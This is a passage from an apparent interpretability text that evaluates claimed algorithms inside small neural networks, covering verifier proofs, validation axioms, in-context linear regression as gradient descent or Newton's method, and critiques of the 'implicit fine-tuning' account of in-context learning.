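score(*z*) = − Σ (*b* · *Mb*′) × max(0, *a* · (*b* − *b*′)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of vectors *b* and *b*′ in the set, *a* is a fixed vector and *M* is the matrix for *x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹. If *z* is right, *M* leaves every vector where it is. The pairs with *b* = *b*′ have the largest products, but their weight is zero, so they subtract nothing. If *z* is wrong, *M* moves some vectors onto others, and large products appear in pairs whose weight isn't zero. With the five vectors of *S*₅ at their natural scale, a wrong answer that swaps two of them lowers the score by |*a* · (*b* − *b*′)|.

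### Judging explanations by the proofs they allow

The formula could be plausible and still not describe this network, so Wu and colleagues tested it. They argue that if we understand a network, we should be able to prove that it is accurate with less work than testing every input.

They write a program called a verifier, which takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can only produce a weak guarantee. A verifier that always returns 0% is valid but useless, while one that tests all 14,400 pairs in *S*₅ finds the exact accuracy but needs no explanation. A good explanation should let the verifier guarantee a high accuracy in less time than it takes to test every pair. A record of the verifier's run counts as a proof, and a faster run makes a shorter proof.

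Wu and colleagues' verifier uses the explanation to build an idealised network, calculates how far the correct answer's score leads the others in that network, and bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. If that difference is too small to overturn the lead for an input pair, the real network must be correct on that pair. The formula helps because the ideal scores depend only on *x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹, so the lead is the same for every pair.

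For *S*₅, the explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and the verifier ran three times faster than testing every pair. Wu and colleagues could not obtain a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. Their conclusion that those explanations were incomplete seems right, because an explanation that omits the relation between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights contains too little information for the verifier to produce a useful guarantee.

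The result doesn't prove that the earlier accounts were false. A guarantee depends on how skilfully someone turns an explanation into a verifier, and here one team did this for both its own account and the rival ones. For the same reason, we can't tell whether the networks without a 95% guarantee used another mechanism or were too noisy for the proof. The test also can't distinguish two explanations that lead to the same idealised network, as the OR and AND formulas would in the hand-built XOR network. But it does tie the explanation to the actual weights and measure how much the explanation leaves out.

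### Checking every step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose to check an explanation at every step instead of through a guarantee about the whole. They need one function that translates the network's activations into the values of the claimed algorithm, and another that translates back. They then require an explanation to satisfy four axioms:

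| Axiom | Test |
| --- | --- |
| Component equivalence | Translate the network's activations before a step, apply the claimed step, and compare the result with the translated activations after it |
| Prefix equivalence | Run the claimed algorithm from the input up to a step, and compare its values with the translated activations there |
| Component replaceability | Use the claimed step in place of the network's own, and check whether the final answer changes |
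| Prefix replaceability | Use the claimed algorithm for everything up to a step, and check whether the final answer changes |

Each axiom holds up to an error rate *ε*, the largest share of inputs on which its test may fail. The two prefix axioms are needed because small errors can accumulate. If each of 100 steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole explanation could pass the component tests and still be wrong on every input. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues gave evidence resembling the component tests but did not run the prefix tests.

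On the network that adds modulo 113, the claimed algorithm passed all four with *ε* = 0.000335. This is the upper end of a confidence interval and corresponds to no failures on the roughly 8,900 pairs the network had not trained on.

The perfect result depends on a generous definition of agreement. The algorithm's second step produces ten numbers, the sines and cosines of *w*(*a* + *b*) on five circles. Palumbo and colleagues counted two sets of these numbers as equal if they had the same effect on the rest of both the network and the claimed algorithm. When they instead rounded the numbers to one decimal place, *ε* for the two equivalence axioms was 1, the worst possible value. This is less bad than it sounds, because all ten numbers have to round correctly at once, and Nanda and colleagues' waves left between 2% and 7% of the variance unexplained, which implies typical errors of 0.1 to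 0.2.

Even so, the generous definition brings back part of the problem with matching outputs. A pizza network would hold the same sines and cosines as a clock network, multiplied by its distance factor, so it might well pass as a clock if its final answers were the same. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that comparing values this way limits how well the equivalence axioms can check what happens inside the network.

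Comparing internal values can reveal some differences that swapping them cannot. Suppose the proposed algorithm stores *x*, but the network stores 1/*x* and uses it to get the same answers. Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing cannot detect this, because any swap that carries the right *x* also carries the right 1/*x*. The equivalence axioms can detect it if the translation has to be linear, since no linear function turns 1/*x* into *x* on more than two values. Without that restriction, the translation can compute the reciprocal, and the difference goes undetected. Sutter and colleagues found the most general form of this loophole.

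The benefit is clearer in Palumbo and colleagues' other test case, a two-layer transformer that decides whether five true-or-false variables can satisfy ten conditions, each of the form "this or that". They concluded that the network first reads the conditions and then tests assignments of the variables, using 34 neurons that respond when particular assignments work. When they corrupted 1% of the conditions in the first step of this explanation, the results of the component tests for the later steps did not change. The prefix tests showed the errors carrying into later steps, and the error rate for the final answer rose from 1.3% to 3.2%.

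They also compared two descriptions of the 34 neurons. In the simpler one, a neuron switches on if any assignment on a short list works. The other uses small decision trees, which allow exceptions. Replacing the network's own steps with the simpler description changed the final answer on about 0.3% of inputs, compared with 1.3% for the trees. But the simpler description was wrong about which neurons were active on about 31% of inputs, compared with 18% for the trees. A researcher who compared only final answers would have chosen the description that fits the neurons less well.

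## In-context linear regression read as an optimisation algorithm

Researchers could test the XOR and modular-addition networks on every possible input, but they can't do this for linear regression because its inputs are arbitrary numbers. The proposed algorithms improve an initial guess step by step, so the trace is a sequence of estimates. Researchers claim that a transformer's successive layers go through the same sequence.

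Shivam Garg and colleagues set out the task in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). A prompt lists pairs *x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂ and so on, then gives a new *x*, and the transformer has to predict its *y*. Every pair in a prompt follows the same rule *y* = *w* · *x*, but each prompt has its own *w*. If the prompt gives (1, 2), (2, 4) and then 3, for example, the answer is 6 because *w* is 2. In the original experiments, each *x* had 20 coordinates. The transformer's weights stay fixed while it answers, so it has to work out the rule from the examples. Researchers call this ability in-context learning.

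The best possible method for this task is least squares, which chooses the *w* that minimises the sum of squared errors. Garg and colleagues' transformers did about as well. *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (2024) recounts that, on noisy data, later transformers matched ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalises large weights. But several methods reach the least squares answer, including an exact formula and various iterative methods, so we can't tell from matching final predictions which one a transformer uses.

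### One attention layer as one gradient step

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed that a single attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent. Gradient descent starts from a guess, usually *w* = 0, and repeatedly moves *w* in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. With *N* examples and a step size *η*, called the learning rate, each step adds

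Δ*w* = (*η*/*N*) Σ (*yⱼ* − *w* · *xⱼ*) *xⱼ*.

The construction uses linear attention. An attention head computes a score for each pair of positions and uses the scores to weight the information it moves. Ordinary heads first rescale the scores so that they are positive and add up to 1, an operation called softmax, while linear heads use the raw scores. In the construction, each example is a single token holding (*xⱼ*, *yⱼ*), and the query token holds the new *x* and a 0. The score between two tokens is the product of their *x*'s, and the information moved is −(*η*/*N*)*yⱼ*. The layer therefore changes the *y* entry of token *i* to

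*yᵢ* − (*η*/*N*) Σ *yⱼ* (*xⱼ* · *xᵢ*).

Starting from *w* = 0, one gradient step gives *w* = (*η*/*N*) Σ *yⱼxⱼ*, so the new entry equals *yᵢ* − *w* · *xᵢ*. For an example, this is the error that remains after the step, and for the query it is the prediction with a minus sign, which the output layer can remove. The layer updates the data instead of *w*, so no token ever holds *w*. A second layer with the same weights uses the remaining errors to take the next gradient descent step.

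With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and *η*/*N* = 0.1, the first step gives *w* = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1. The table shows the *y* entries after each layer.

| Stage | Example with *x* = 1 | Example with *x* = 2 | Query with *x* = 3 | Prediction | Implied *w* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one layer | 1 | 2 | −3 | 3 | 1 |
| After two layers | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
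| After three layers | 0.25 | 0.5 | −5.25 | 5.25 | 1.75 |

Working independently of von Oswald and colleagues, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues showed that a chain of transformer layers with MLPs can implement a gradient step. They also found that trained transformers performed as well as gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that these results don't establish that training finds the weights in Akyürek's construction. Their own construction is simple enough to compare directly with trained weights.

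### What training produced

von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear attention layer on prompts with ten examples and ten input coordinates. They compared it with their construction, after choosing the construction's learning rate to minimise its error. On 10,000 new tasks, the two gave almost the same predictions and responded almost identically to small changes in the query.

The algorithms could still have been different, so the researchers ran three more tests. First, they corrected for a scale factor that has no effect on the output, averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones, and found that the resulting layer had the same loss as either original. Second, they gave both layers larger inputs, or larger rules, than in training, and both layers got worse by the same amount. Third, they applied the trained layer repeatedly, although it had been trained to run only once.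 After they reduced the step size of both methods, its loss fell at the same rate as that of gradient descent.

The agreement in weights is stronger evidence than any agreement in predictions. A linear attention layer depends only on two products of weight matrices, so if these match the construction up to scale, the layer computes the same function on every input, including untested ones.

Whether to call this function gradient descent remains an open question. One gradient step from zero estimates *w* by averaging *yⱼxⱼ* over the examples and multiplying by a constant, and Garg and colleagues listed that average as a separate method. As with the OR and AND formulas in the XOR network, both descriptions fit. The repeated-layer test gives the gradient description some extra content, because averaging alone gives no reason to expect the error to keep falling. But a one-layer network never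 uses the updated examples, so the later steps play no part in how it normally produces its answer.

Trained networks with several linear attention layers outperformed plain gradient descent at the same number of steps, so it did not describe them well. von Oswald and colleagues found a better match with a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step, replacing *x* with (*I* − *γXX*ᵀ)*x*, where *I* is the identity matrix, the columns of *X* are the example inputs and *γ* is adjustable. The match was again almost perfect for one layer applied twice. It was also almost perfect for five separate layers, but only after the researchers tuned a learning rate and a *γ* for each layer, ten parameters in all. Pylyshyn worried about this kind of fitting. The weights also gave less support than before, because averaging the trained and constructed weights of the five-layer network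 increased the loss.

The match was also weaker in networks with softmax and other standard parts. When *x* and *y* came as separate tokens, as in Garg and colleagues' prompts, a two-layer network matched one gradient step instead of two. Its first layer became sensitive to the next token shortly before performance improved, which suggests that the layer copies each *y* into the token with its *x*. The number of layers therefore doesn't always equal the number of gradient steps. von Oswald and colleagues expect their results to explain only part of in-context learning, although they hypothesise that language models use similar mechanisms, a claim we discuss in the next section.

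### Matching layers to steps

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023), Fu, Chen and colleagues argued that a full transformer does something faster than gradient descent. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 12 layers and softmax attention on Garg and colleagues' task, with up to 40 examples. They then compared its layers with the steps of gradient descent and of iterative Newton, which approximates the matrix inverse in the least squares formula. If *X* now has one example per row and *S* = *X*ᵀ*X*, iterative Newton improves an estimate *M* of the inverse of *S* by the rule

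*Mₖ*₊₁ = 2*Mₖ* − *MₖSMₖ*,

and its estimate of *w* is *MₖX*ᵀ*y*. It is a second-order method, meaning that it uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope.

Fu and colleagues measured the agreement between two solvers in two ways:

- **Similarity of errors.** Each solver predicts *y*₂ from the first pair, *y*₃ from the first two pairs, and so on, which gives a list of errors. The measure is the cosine similarity between the two solvers' lists, averaged over random sequences.
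- **Similarity of induced weights.** A transformer never states its *w*, so the researcher holds the examples fixed, collects predictions for many queries, and finds the *w* that best fits those predictions. The measure is the cosine similarity between the two solvers' fitted weights, averaged over the number of examples and over random sequences.

Comparing errors is a stricter test than comparing predictions, because two accurate solvers give similar predictions but may make different errors. Both comparisons measure how each layer behaves as a solver, without examining the network's internal values directly.

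The comparison has two adjustable parts, the readout and the number of steps. A middle layer has no prediction of its own, so Fu and colleagues fitted a new readout for each layer, a linear function that turns the layer's activations into a prediction of *y*. This shows what an added function can extract from the layer, which may not be what later layers use. For each layer, they then chose the step of gradient descent or Newton's method with the highest similarity. Any network that approaches the least squares answer fairly smoothly is likely to resemble some step of each method, so a high similarity at one layer is weak evidence that the network uses either method.

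The number of steps that best matches each layer is more informative. From layer 3 to layer 9, each additional layer matched about three more Newton iterations. The last few layers matched about 21 iterations, by which point Newton's method had essentially reached the least squares answer. Gradient descent could match the later layers about as closely, but the number of steps it needed grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. The induced weights showed the same pattern.

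Fu and colleagues also tried data whose variance was 100 times larger in some directions than in others. This slows gradient descent, because a step small enough for the high-variance directions makes little progress in the rest. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, while the transformer still matched 21 iterations of Newton's method.

An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads its input one item at a time, shows how misleading the best-matching step can be. Its errors most closely matched those of Newton's method stopped after five iterations. But the LSTM did better on recent examples than on earlier ones, while five Newton iterations did equally well on both, so it was clearly running a different algorithm, one that resembled gradient descent using one example at a time. The LSTM's predictions also didn't improve from layer to layer, which suggests that fitting a new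 readout doesn't automatically produce the improvement seen in transformers.

### The one-dimensional case

With one input coordinate, we can work out exactly why the spacing between layers matters more than the match at any one layer. Let *s* be the sum of the squared *x*'s and *c* the sum of the products *xy*, so the least squares answer is *c*/*s*. In the earlier example, *s* = 5 and *c* = 10, so the answer is 2. With *r* = *η*/*N*, gradient descent updates *w* to *w* + *r*(*c* − *sw*). Each step multiplies the share of the answer still missing by 1 − *rs*, so after *t* steps that share is (1 − *rs*)*ᵗ*. When *r* = 0.1, the shares in the example are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on.

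Newton keeps an estimate *m* of 1/*s* and updates it to 2*m* − *sm*². Its missing share is 1 − *sm*, and after an update this becomes

1 − *s*(2*m* − *sm*²) = (1 − *sm*)².

Each Newton iteration therefore squares the missing share, *m*. If *m* starts at *r* = 0.5, the shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.0625 and so on. The share at Newton step *k* equals the share at gradient step 2*ᵏ*.

| Newton step | Estimate of *w* | Missing share | Gradient step with the same estimate |
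| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.875 | 0.0625 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.992 | 0.0039 | 8 |

A layer whose estimate is 1.875 could have reached either Newton step 2 or gradient step 4, and we can't determine which from that layer alone. More data wouldn't help, because the two steps give the same estimate on every prompt. With several layers, we can compare the spacing between steps. Layers that match Newton steps 3, 6 and 9 also match gradient steps 8, 64 and 512. If the layers are taking Newton steps, each does the same amount of work, whereas with gradient steps the work grows eightfold per layer. Fu and colleagues prefer the Newton description because a transformer with 12 layers could hardly carry out hundreds of gradient steps one after another. This is a good reason, but it comes from what we know about transformers and not from the match itself.

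By the same calculation, three Newton iterations raise the missing share to its eighth power. A single-step method with the same effect would match the layers equally well, because the network is measured only between layers. A match with "three Newton iterations per layer" therefore doesn't establish that each layer performs three separate steps. Comparing sorting programs after each pass instead of after each comparison has the same weakness.

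With more coordinates, the equality still holds if Newton's first estimate of the inverse is *r* times the identity matrix. Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of *S* instead, so their two sequences coincide only approximately. One-dimensional data would also make their second measure useless, because all positive estimates of *w* point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is always 1. In 20 dimensions the direction changes as the solver converges, and they report the same pattern when they measure distances instead of angles.

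They conclude that transformers approximate some second-order method, not necessarily iterative Newton, because a related method called BFGS, which estimates curvature from successive gradients, also matched the layers at a steady rate. They prove that a transformer can run *k* Newton iterations in *k* + 8 layers, but the construction in the proof doesn't describe their trained network. It would run only 4 iterations in 12 layers, while the trained network matched 21, and it replaces softmax attention with a simpler kind. So nobody has matched the 12-layer network's trained weights to constructed ones, whereas von Oswald and colleagues did this for their single layer.

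### A gradient descent that keeps up with Newton

*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) made the contrast between gradient descent and second-order methods less clear by proving that GD++, with suitable settings, converges about as fast as Newton's method. The number of steps GD++ needs grows with log *κ* + log log(1/*ε*), where *κ* is how much the data's spread differs between directions and *ε* is the permitted error. Plain gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to *κ* log(1/*ε*).

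The speed comes from transforming the inputs. GD++ multiplies the inputs in a direction with sum of squares *λ* by 1 − *γλ*, so the new sum of squares is *λ*(1 − *γλ*)². If the sums in two directions are 4 and 1, a step with *γ* = 1/12 changes them to 1.78 and 0.84, and the ratio between them falls from 4 to 2.1. If we set *γ* at each later step to 1/(3*L*), where *L* is the larger current sum, the ratio falls to 1.3 and then to 1.05. Once the sums are nearly equal, a single gradient step of the right size nearly reaches the least-squares solution.

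In a footnote, Fu and colleagues acknowledge that GD++, a variant of gradient descent, can mimic Newton's method by approximating the inverse implicitly, and they count this as support for their claim. It supports their claim about speed, but it weakens the conclusion that transformers use a second-order method instead of gradient descent, because GD++ can be described as either. Von Oswald and colleagues had already matched GD++ to their deeper networks, so the two teams may disagree less about what transformers compute than their titles suggest. They studied different architectures, however, so we can't assume that the GPT-2 model also runs GD++.

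Vladymyrov and colleagues also proved that in any network made only of linear attention layers, the prediction after each layer is some weight vector *w* multiplied by the query. This vector depends on the examples, often in a complicated way, but it always exists, even in an untrained network. Finding a *w* at every layer is therefore no evidence that the network learned to solve regression. The evidence has to come from how *w* changes between layers.

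The algorithm a network learns depends on its training data. Vladymyrov and colleagues trained linear transformers on prompts of 20 examples with ten coordinates, varying the noise between prompts. Stronger noise makes the examples less reliable, so a solver should shrink its estimate more. With 20 examples, ridge regression multiplies the least squares answer by roughly 0.95 when the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and by 0.44 when it is 5. GD++ could not adapt and behaved as if the noise were always the same. Less restricted linear transformers did adapt. Their layers could rescale the *y*'s depending on their size and take smaller steps when the examples fitted a straight line badly. With five or more layers and noise levels drawn from a continuous range, they matched or beat ridge regression with a tuned noise estimate.

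So "linear transformers learn by GD++" applies at best to networks trained on one noise level. In another experiment, Vladymyrov and colleagues trained networks on only two noise levels and compared unrestricted weight matrices with diagonal ones. The unrestricted networks were more accurate at those two levels, but the diagonal networks did better at new levels. Here too, inputs outside the training data revealed a difference that could matter to a user.

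### Inputs that mislead one solver

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, altered a few of the examples in a prompt to force one solver to give a particular wrong answer, then gave the altered prompt to another solver. If the two solvers use the same algorithm, the second should give the same wrong answer. (Johannes von Oswald also co-wrote the paper that proposed gradient descent as the algorithm transformers use for in-context linear regression.)

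Anwar and colleagues prove that an attacker can make a trained one-layer linear transformer give any answer by altering a single example in the prompt. On the earlier prompt, one gradient step from zero predicts 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) × 3 = 3 for the query 3. Changing the second example from (2, 4) to (9.5, 4) raises the prediction to 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 9.5) × 3 = 12. Least squares gives 1.3 on the altered prompt, so the attack doesn't transfer to it.

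For larger transformers, they found the alterations by optimisation. They chose some of the 40 examples, set the values under attack to zero, and adjusted them until the transformer's prediction came close to the target. They made the targets by mixing the true rule with an unrelated one, so some were near the right answer and others far from it. They counted an attack as successful only if the squared difference between the second solver's prediction and the target was small, so a wrong prediction far from the target did not count.

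They made three comparisons:

| Attack built for | Attack tried on | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-layer linear transformer (one gradient step) | GPT-2-style transformers of several depths | Predictions became worse but did not move to the target |
| Least squares, and separately GPT-2-style transformers | The other of the two | Predictions diverged as targets moved further from the right answer, and more so when the attack was built for a transformer |
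| GPT-2-style transformers | The same architecture trained from another random seed | Good transfer with 3 or 6 layers, and increasingly poor transfer in larger networks |

The failure in the first comparison is the least surprising, because nobody who has looked closely expects a deep softmax transformer to take only one gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues had already found that deeper linear networks outperform plain gradient descent. Anwar and colleagues did not build attacks for GD++ or iterative Newton.

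The least squares comparison is closer to Fu and colleagues' claim, because they found that the last few layers essentially compute least squares. Those layers can't be doing so on altered prompts if the predictions differ this much. The network could still be running something like Newton's method, since an iterative method may fail on unusual inputs where the exact formula doesn't. On the altered prompt above, where *s* has risen from 5 to 91.25, one further gradient step takes the prediction from 12 to −85.5. The first Newton iteration gives the same result, because it equals the second gradient step. An attack built for a fixed number of Newton iterations would be a better test of Fu and colleagues' account.

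Even then, a successful transfer would not rule out some rival algorithms. In one dimension, every prompt that misleads Newton step 3 also misleads gradient step 8, because the two compute the same function. Transfer can show that two solvers respond differently to strange inputs, but it can't show the steps they take to reach their answers.

The comparison between random seeds bears on every claim of the form "transformers learn algorithm A". If two networks with the same architecture and training respond differently to attacks, one algorithm may not describe both. Anwar and colleagues note that their method is not mechanistic, and that the networks might be running the same algorithm with different parameters. An optimised attack is also likely to exploit small imperfections in how a particular network approximates its algorithm, and large networks can have more of these. The claim may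 not have been meant to cover such inputs, as when we overwrote selection sort's list.

Transformers with similar accuracy on normal prompts can still behave differently on other prompts. When Anwar and colleagues trained some transformers on prompts with attacked *x* values, the models became much harder to mislead and lost very little accuracy on normal prompts. Training against attacks on three examples also protected them against attacks on seven.

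### Ten runs of one small transformer

Katsuyuki Hagiwara has looked for differences between runs inside the network. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, considered rules with one input, a slope and an intercept. The least squares prediction at a new point *u* is then

*ȳ* + (*C*/*V*)(*u* − *x̄*),

where *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages of the examples, *V* is the variance of the *x*'s, and *C* is the covariance of *x* and *y*. Attention can easily multiply and add but not divide, which is one reason to expect gradient descent, since it replaces division with repeated multiplication. But transformers also contain layer normalisation, which divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries. Hagiwara constructed a two-layer network that makes this standard deviation proportional to *V* and so performs the division directly.

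Hagiwara looked for the internal value that the construction predicts. In ten trained networks with the same architecture, he measured the correlation between 1/*V* and the inverse of the standard deviation in the second layer. It exceeded 0.9 in two networks and was about zero in another. The most accurate of the ten had a correlation of only 0.51, which led Hagiwara to suggest that this network solves the task in another way. A researcher who examined only one network could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

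A follow-up, Hagiwara's *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), improved the construction by keeping the query out of the averages. Again two of ten networks had correlations above 0.9. This time one of them was also the most accurate, with an average squared error of 0.000058. But the next most accurate network had a correlation of only 0.46.

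Hagiwara looked more closely at the most accurate network, whose output fitted the least squares formula almost perfectly. This is weak evidence about mechanism, because the network was trained to match the least squares prediction. Four gradient steps with a well-chosen learning rate had an error of 0.000061, nearly the same as the network's. The better argument against gradient descent is that two layers are probably too few for four steps, since Hagiwara's own construction needs three layers for two steps.

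The trained network's internals only partly matched the construction. The query's position supplied almost all of the part of the answer that varies with *u*, as in the construction, but most of *ȳ* came from the positions of the examples instead. Both sources also contained terms that are not in the formula, such as *ȳ*/*V*, with coefficients of 0.722 and −0.720, which cancelled in the output. Hagiwara attributes these differences to linear attention's ability to produce the same output from different internal representations, and concludes that the network uses the construction apart from that ambiguity. This conclusion is plausible for the slope, where the measured standard deviation closely tracks the quantity that the formula divides by, but a correlation does not show that the network uses the value. An interchange intervention could test this by inserting the standard deviation from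 a prompt with a different *V* and checking whether the predicted slope changes by the corresponding factor.

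## In-context learning compared with fine-tuning in a language model

The transformers in the regression experiments trained only on regression prompts. A language model trains on ordinary text, yet it can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, such as sentences labelled "positive" or "negative". Developers can also teach it the task by fine-tuning, which changes its weights by training it further on the examples. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) claimed in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that examples in a prompt change a model's activations much as fine-tuning on those examples would, so in-context learning is "implicit finetuning".

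This goes further than the claims about regression, where the transformer supposedly runs gradient descent on a small inner model, the weights *w*. Here the language model itself supposedly learns by gradient descent.

### How a prompt could act like training

The theoretical argument compares two sums. Suppose a layer multiplies its input *q* by a weight matrix *W*. Each training example *i* adds *eᵢxᵢ*ᵀ to *W*, where *xᵢ* is the layer's input on that example and *eᵢ* is an error signal scaled by the learning rate. After training, the layer's output is

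*Wq* + Σ *eᵢ*(*xᵢ* · *q*).

In a linear attention head, each prompt token has a key *kᵢ*, which determines how much attention it receives, and a value *vᵢ*, the information it passes on. The example tokens therefore add Σ *vᵢ*(*kᵢ* · *q*) to the head's output. This has the same form as the training sum, so attending to the examples has the same effect as adding Σ *vᵢkᵢ*ᵀ to a weight matrix.

But a shared form doesn't make *vᵢ* an error signal. In fine-tuning, *eᵢ* depends on how far the model's answer was from the right one, while *vᵢ* is whatever the head's weights produce from a token. The algebra holds for any weights, including random ones. The algebra also omits softmax, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary attention may be more complex. The case for implicit fine-tuning therefore depends on their measurements.

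The researchers used two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six classification datasets. Four are about sentiment or subjectivity (SST2, SST5, MR and Subj), one is about news topics (AGNews), and one asks whether a statement follows from a text (CB). They gave each model up to 32 examples in a prompt, then fine-tuned a copy on the same examples. To make the two procedures comparable, they fine-tuned only the weights that produce keys and values, and took one training step per example in the order of the prompt. They compared both versions with the original model answering without examples (zero-shot).

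- **Similarity of attention output updates (SimAOU).** At the last token of a question, the researcher records each attention layer's output in all three settings and subtracts the zero-shot output from the other two. SimAOU is the cosine similarity between these two changes, averaged over layers and questions.
- **Similarity of attention maps (SimAM).** This is the cosine similarity between the prompted and fine-tuned models' attention scores before softmax. It covers only attention from the last token to the question, since the fine-tuned model has no examples in its prompt.

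For the smaller model, SimAOU averaged 0.186, compared with 0.002 for random changes. SimAM was 0.442, compared with 0.338 between the prompted model and the original one. Results were similar for the larger model.

The outputs of the two methods matched less well. On SST2, the smaller model was 70.5% accurate without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in its prompt. Dai and colleagues point out that, averaged over the datasets, adding examples to the prompt fixed about 86% of the errors that fine-tuning fixed. That overlap is hard to interpret when the model gets most questions right with examples anyway.

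Dai and colleagues also trained a model whose attention included momentum, a technique that speeds up gradient descent by averaging past gradients. Adding momentum raised average accuracy on prompts with examples from 51.9% to 54.7%. But momentum also makes attention give more weight to recent tokens, which they note is known to help language models, so the gain is weak support for implicit fine-tuning.

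### A score of 1/4 for unrelated changes

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined these results on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and the same six datasets. It found that, when calculating SimAOU, Dai and colleagues had normalised every output to length 1 before subtracting the zero-shot output. This can make unrelated changes look similar.

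Suppose the zero-shot output is (1, 0, 0), the prompt adds (0, 1.73, 0) and fine-tuning adds (0, 0, 1.73). The two changes are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. With normalisation, the calculation goes differently:

1. The new outputs are (1, 1.73, 0) and (1, 0, 1.73), both of length 2.
2. Normalising them gives (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.87).
3. Subtracting the zero-shot output gives (−0.5, 0.87, 0) and (−0.5, 0, 0.87).
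4. Both of these have length 1, and their cosine similarity is (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25.

Rescaling shrinks the part that both outputs share with the zero-shot output, so after the subtraction this shrinkage appears as a change they have in common. Deutch and colleagues' calculation is the same for two random vectors, each with a squared length three times that of the zero-shot output, because random vectors with many coordinates are almost at right angles.

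If both changes have the same length, the spurious score is (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the length of the zero-shot output divided by the length of the new output. The score is close to zero for small changes and can approach 1/2 for very large ones. Unrelated changes about 1.2 times as long as the zero-shot output could produce Dai and colleagues' average of 0.186. Their random changes scored almost zero, probably because those changes never went through this normalisation.

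In Deutch and colleagues' own runs, removing normalisation lowered the average score from 0.187 to 0.102 and the score on Subj from 0.18 to 0.06.

SimAM has a different weakness. It compares the attention scores themselves instead of the changes in them, so two models that have both barely changed from the original will look alike. Deutch and colleagues therefore subtracted the zero-shot scores before comparing, and called the new measure SimAM-Δ.

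### The same scores without training

They also ran the comparison on two control models. One was completely untrained. The other kept the trained layer normalisation and embeddings, including those that turn the final vector into token scores, but its other weights were untrained. An untrained model can't learn a task from its prompt, so any similarity it shows can't be due to implicit fine-tuning acquired in training. The table gives the results on five datasets, with SimAOU computed without normalisation.

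| Measure | Model | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimAOU | Trained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| SimAOU | Trained embeddings only | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| SimAOU | Untrained | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| SimAM-Δ | Trained | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| SimAM-Δ | Trained embeddings only | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
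| SimAM-Δ | Untrained | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

On SimAOU, the trained model beats both controls only on CB, a very small dataset that Deutch and colleagues describe as unstable. On SimAM-Δ, it leads on SST2, SST5 and Subj, and averages 0.22 over the five datasets, compared with 0.15 for the untrained model. Its lead on SST5 is far larger than the variation between runs, but its leads on SST2 and Subj are not. Deutch and colleagues summarize their results as showing that untrained models score at least as high as trained ones, which is right about attention outputs but too sweeping about attention maps.

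SimAOU scores don't show that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning, because the score is about the same in an untrained model, which can't learn in context at all. Deutch and colleagues call this result strong evidence against Dai and colleagues' claim. That seems overstated, since a measure that can't distinguish trained from untrained models is poor evidence in either direction. The low scores are a better reason to doubt the claim. Even in the trained model, the cosine similarity is only 0.102, which corresponds to an angle of about 84°, so the two changes point in very different directions.

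Other measures have failed the same kind of check, including IIA with non-linear maps on the equality task. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations using a few features from a large set. In many settings, common quality scores for these features were similar for trained and random transformers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends using a randomised network as the null hypothesis in a statistical test, but calls passing this test a low bar.

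### Information from later layers

Deutch and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on any score. Examples in a prompt can affect a layer only through the layers before it, because activations pass through the model in one direction. Fine-tuning violates this property, which they call layer causality, because the gradient for a layer's weights depends on how every later layer uses its output. A single pass through the model therefore has no obvious way to compute the fine-tuning update.

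They designed a variant of gradient descent that respects the order of the layers. It passes each layer's output directly to the model's final readout, which gives a provisional prediction of the next token. It then adjusts that layer's weights to improve the prediction, without sending any gradient to other layers.

| Average over six datasets | Ordinary fine-tuning | Layer-causal variant |
| --- | --- | --- |
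| SimAOU, normalised | 0.187 | 0.279 |
| SimAOU, not normalised | 0.102 | 0.167 |
| SimAM | 0.435 | 0.283 |
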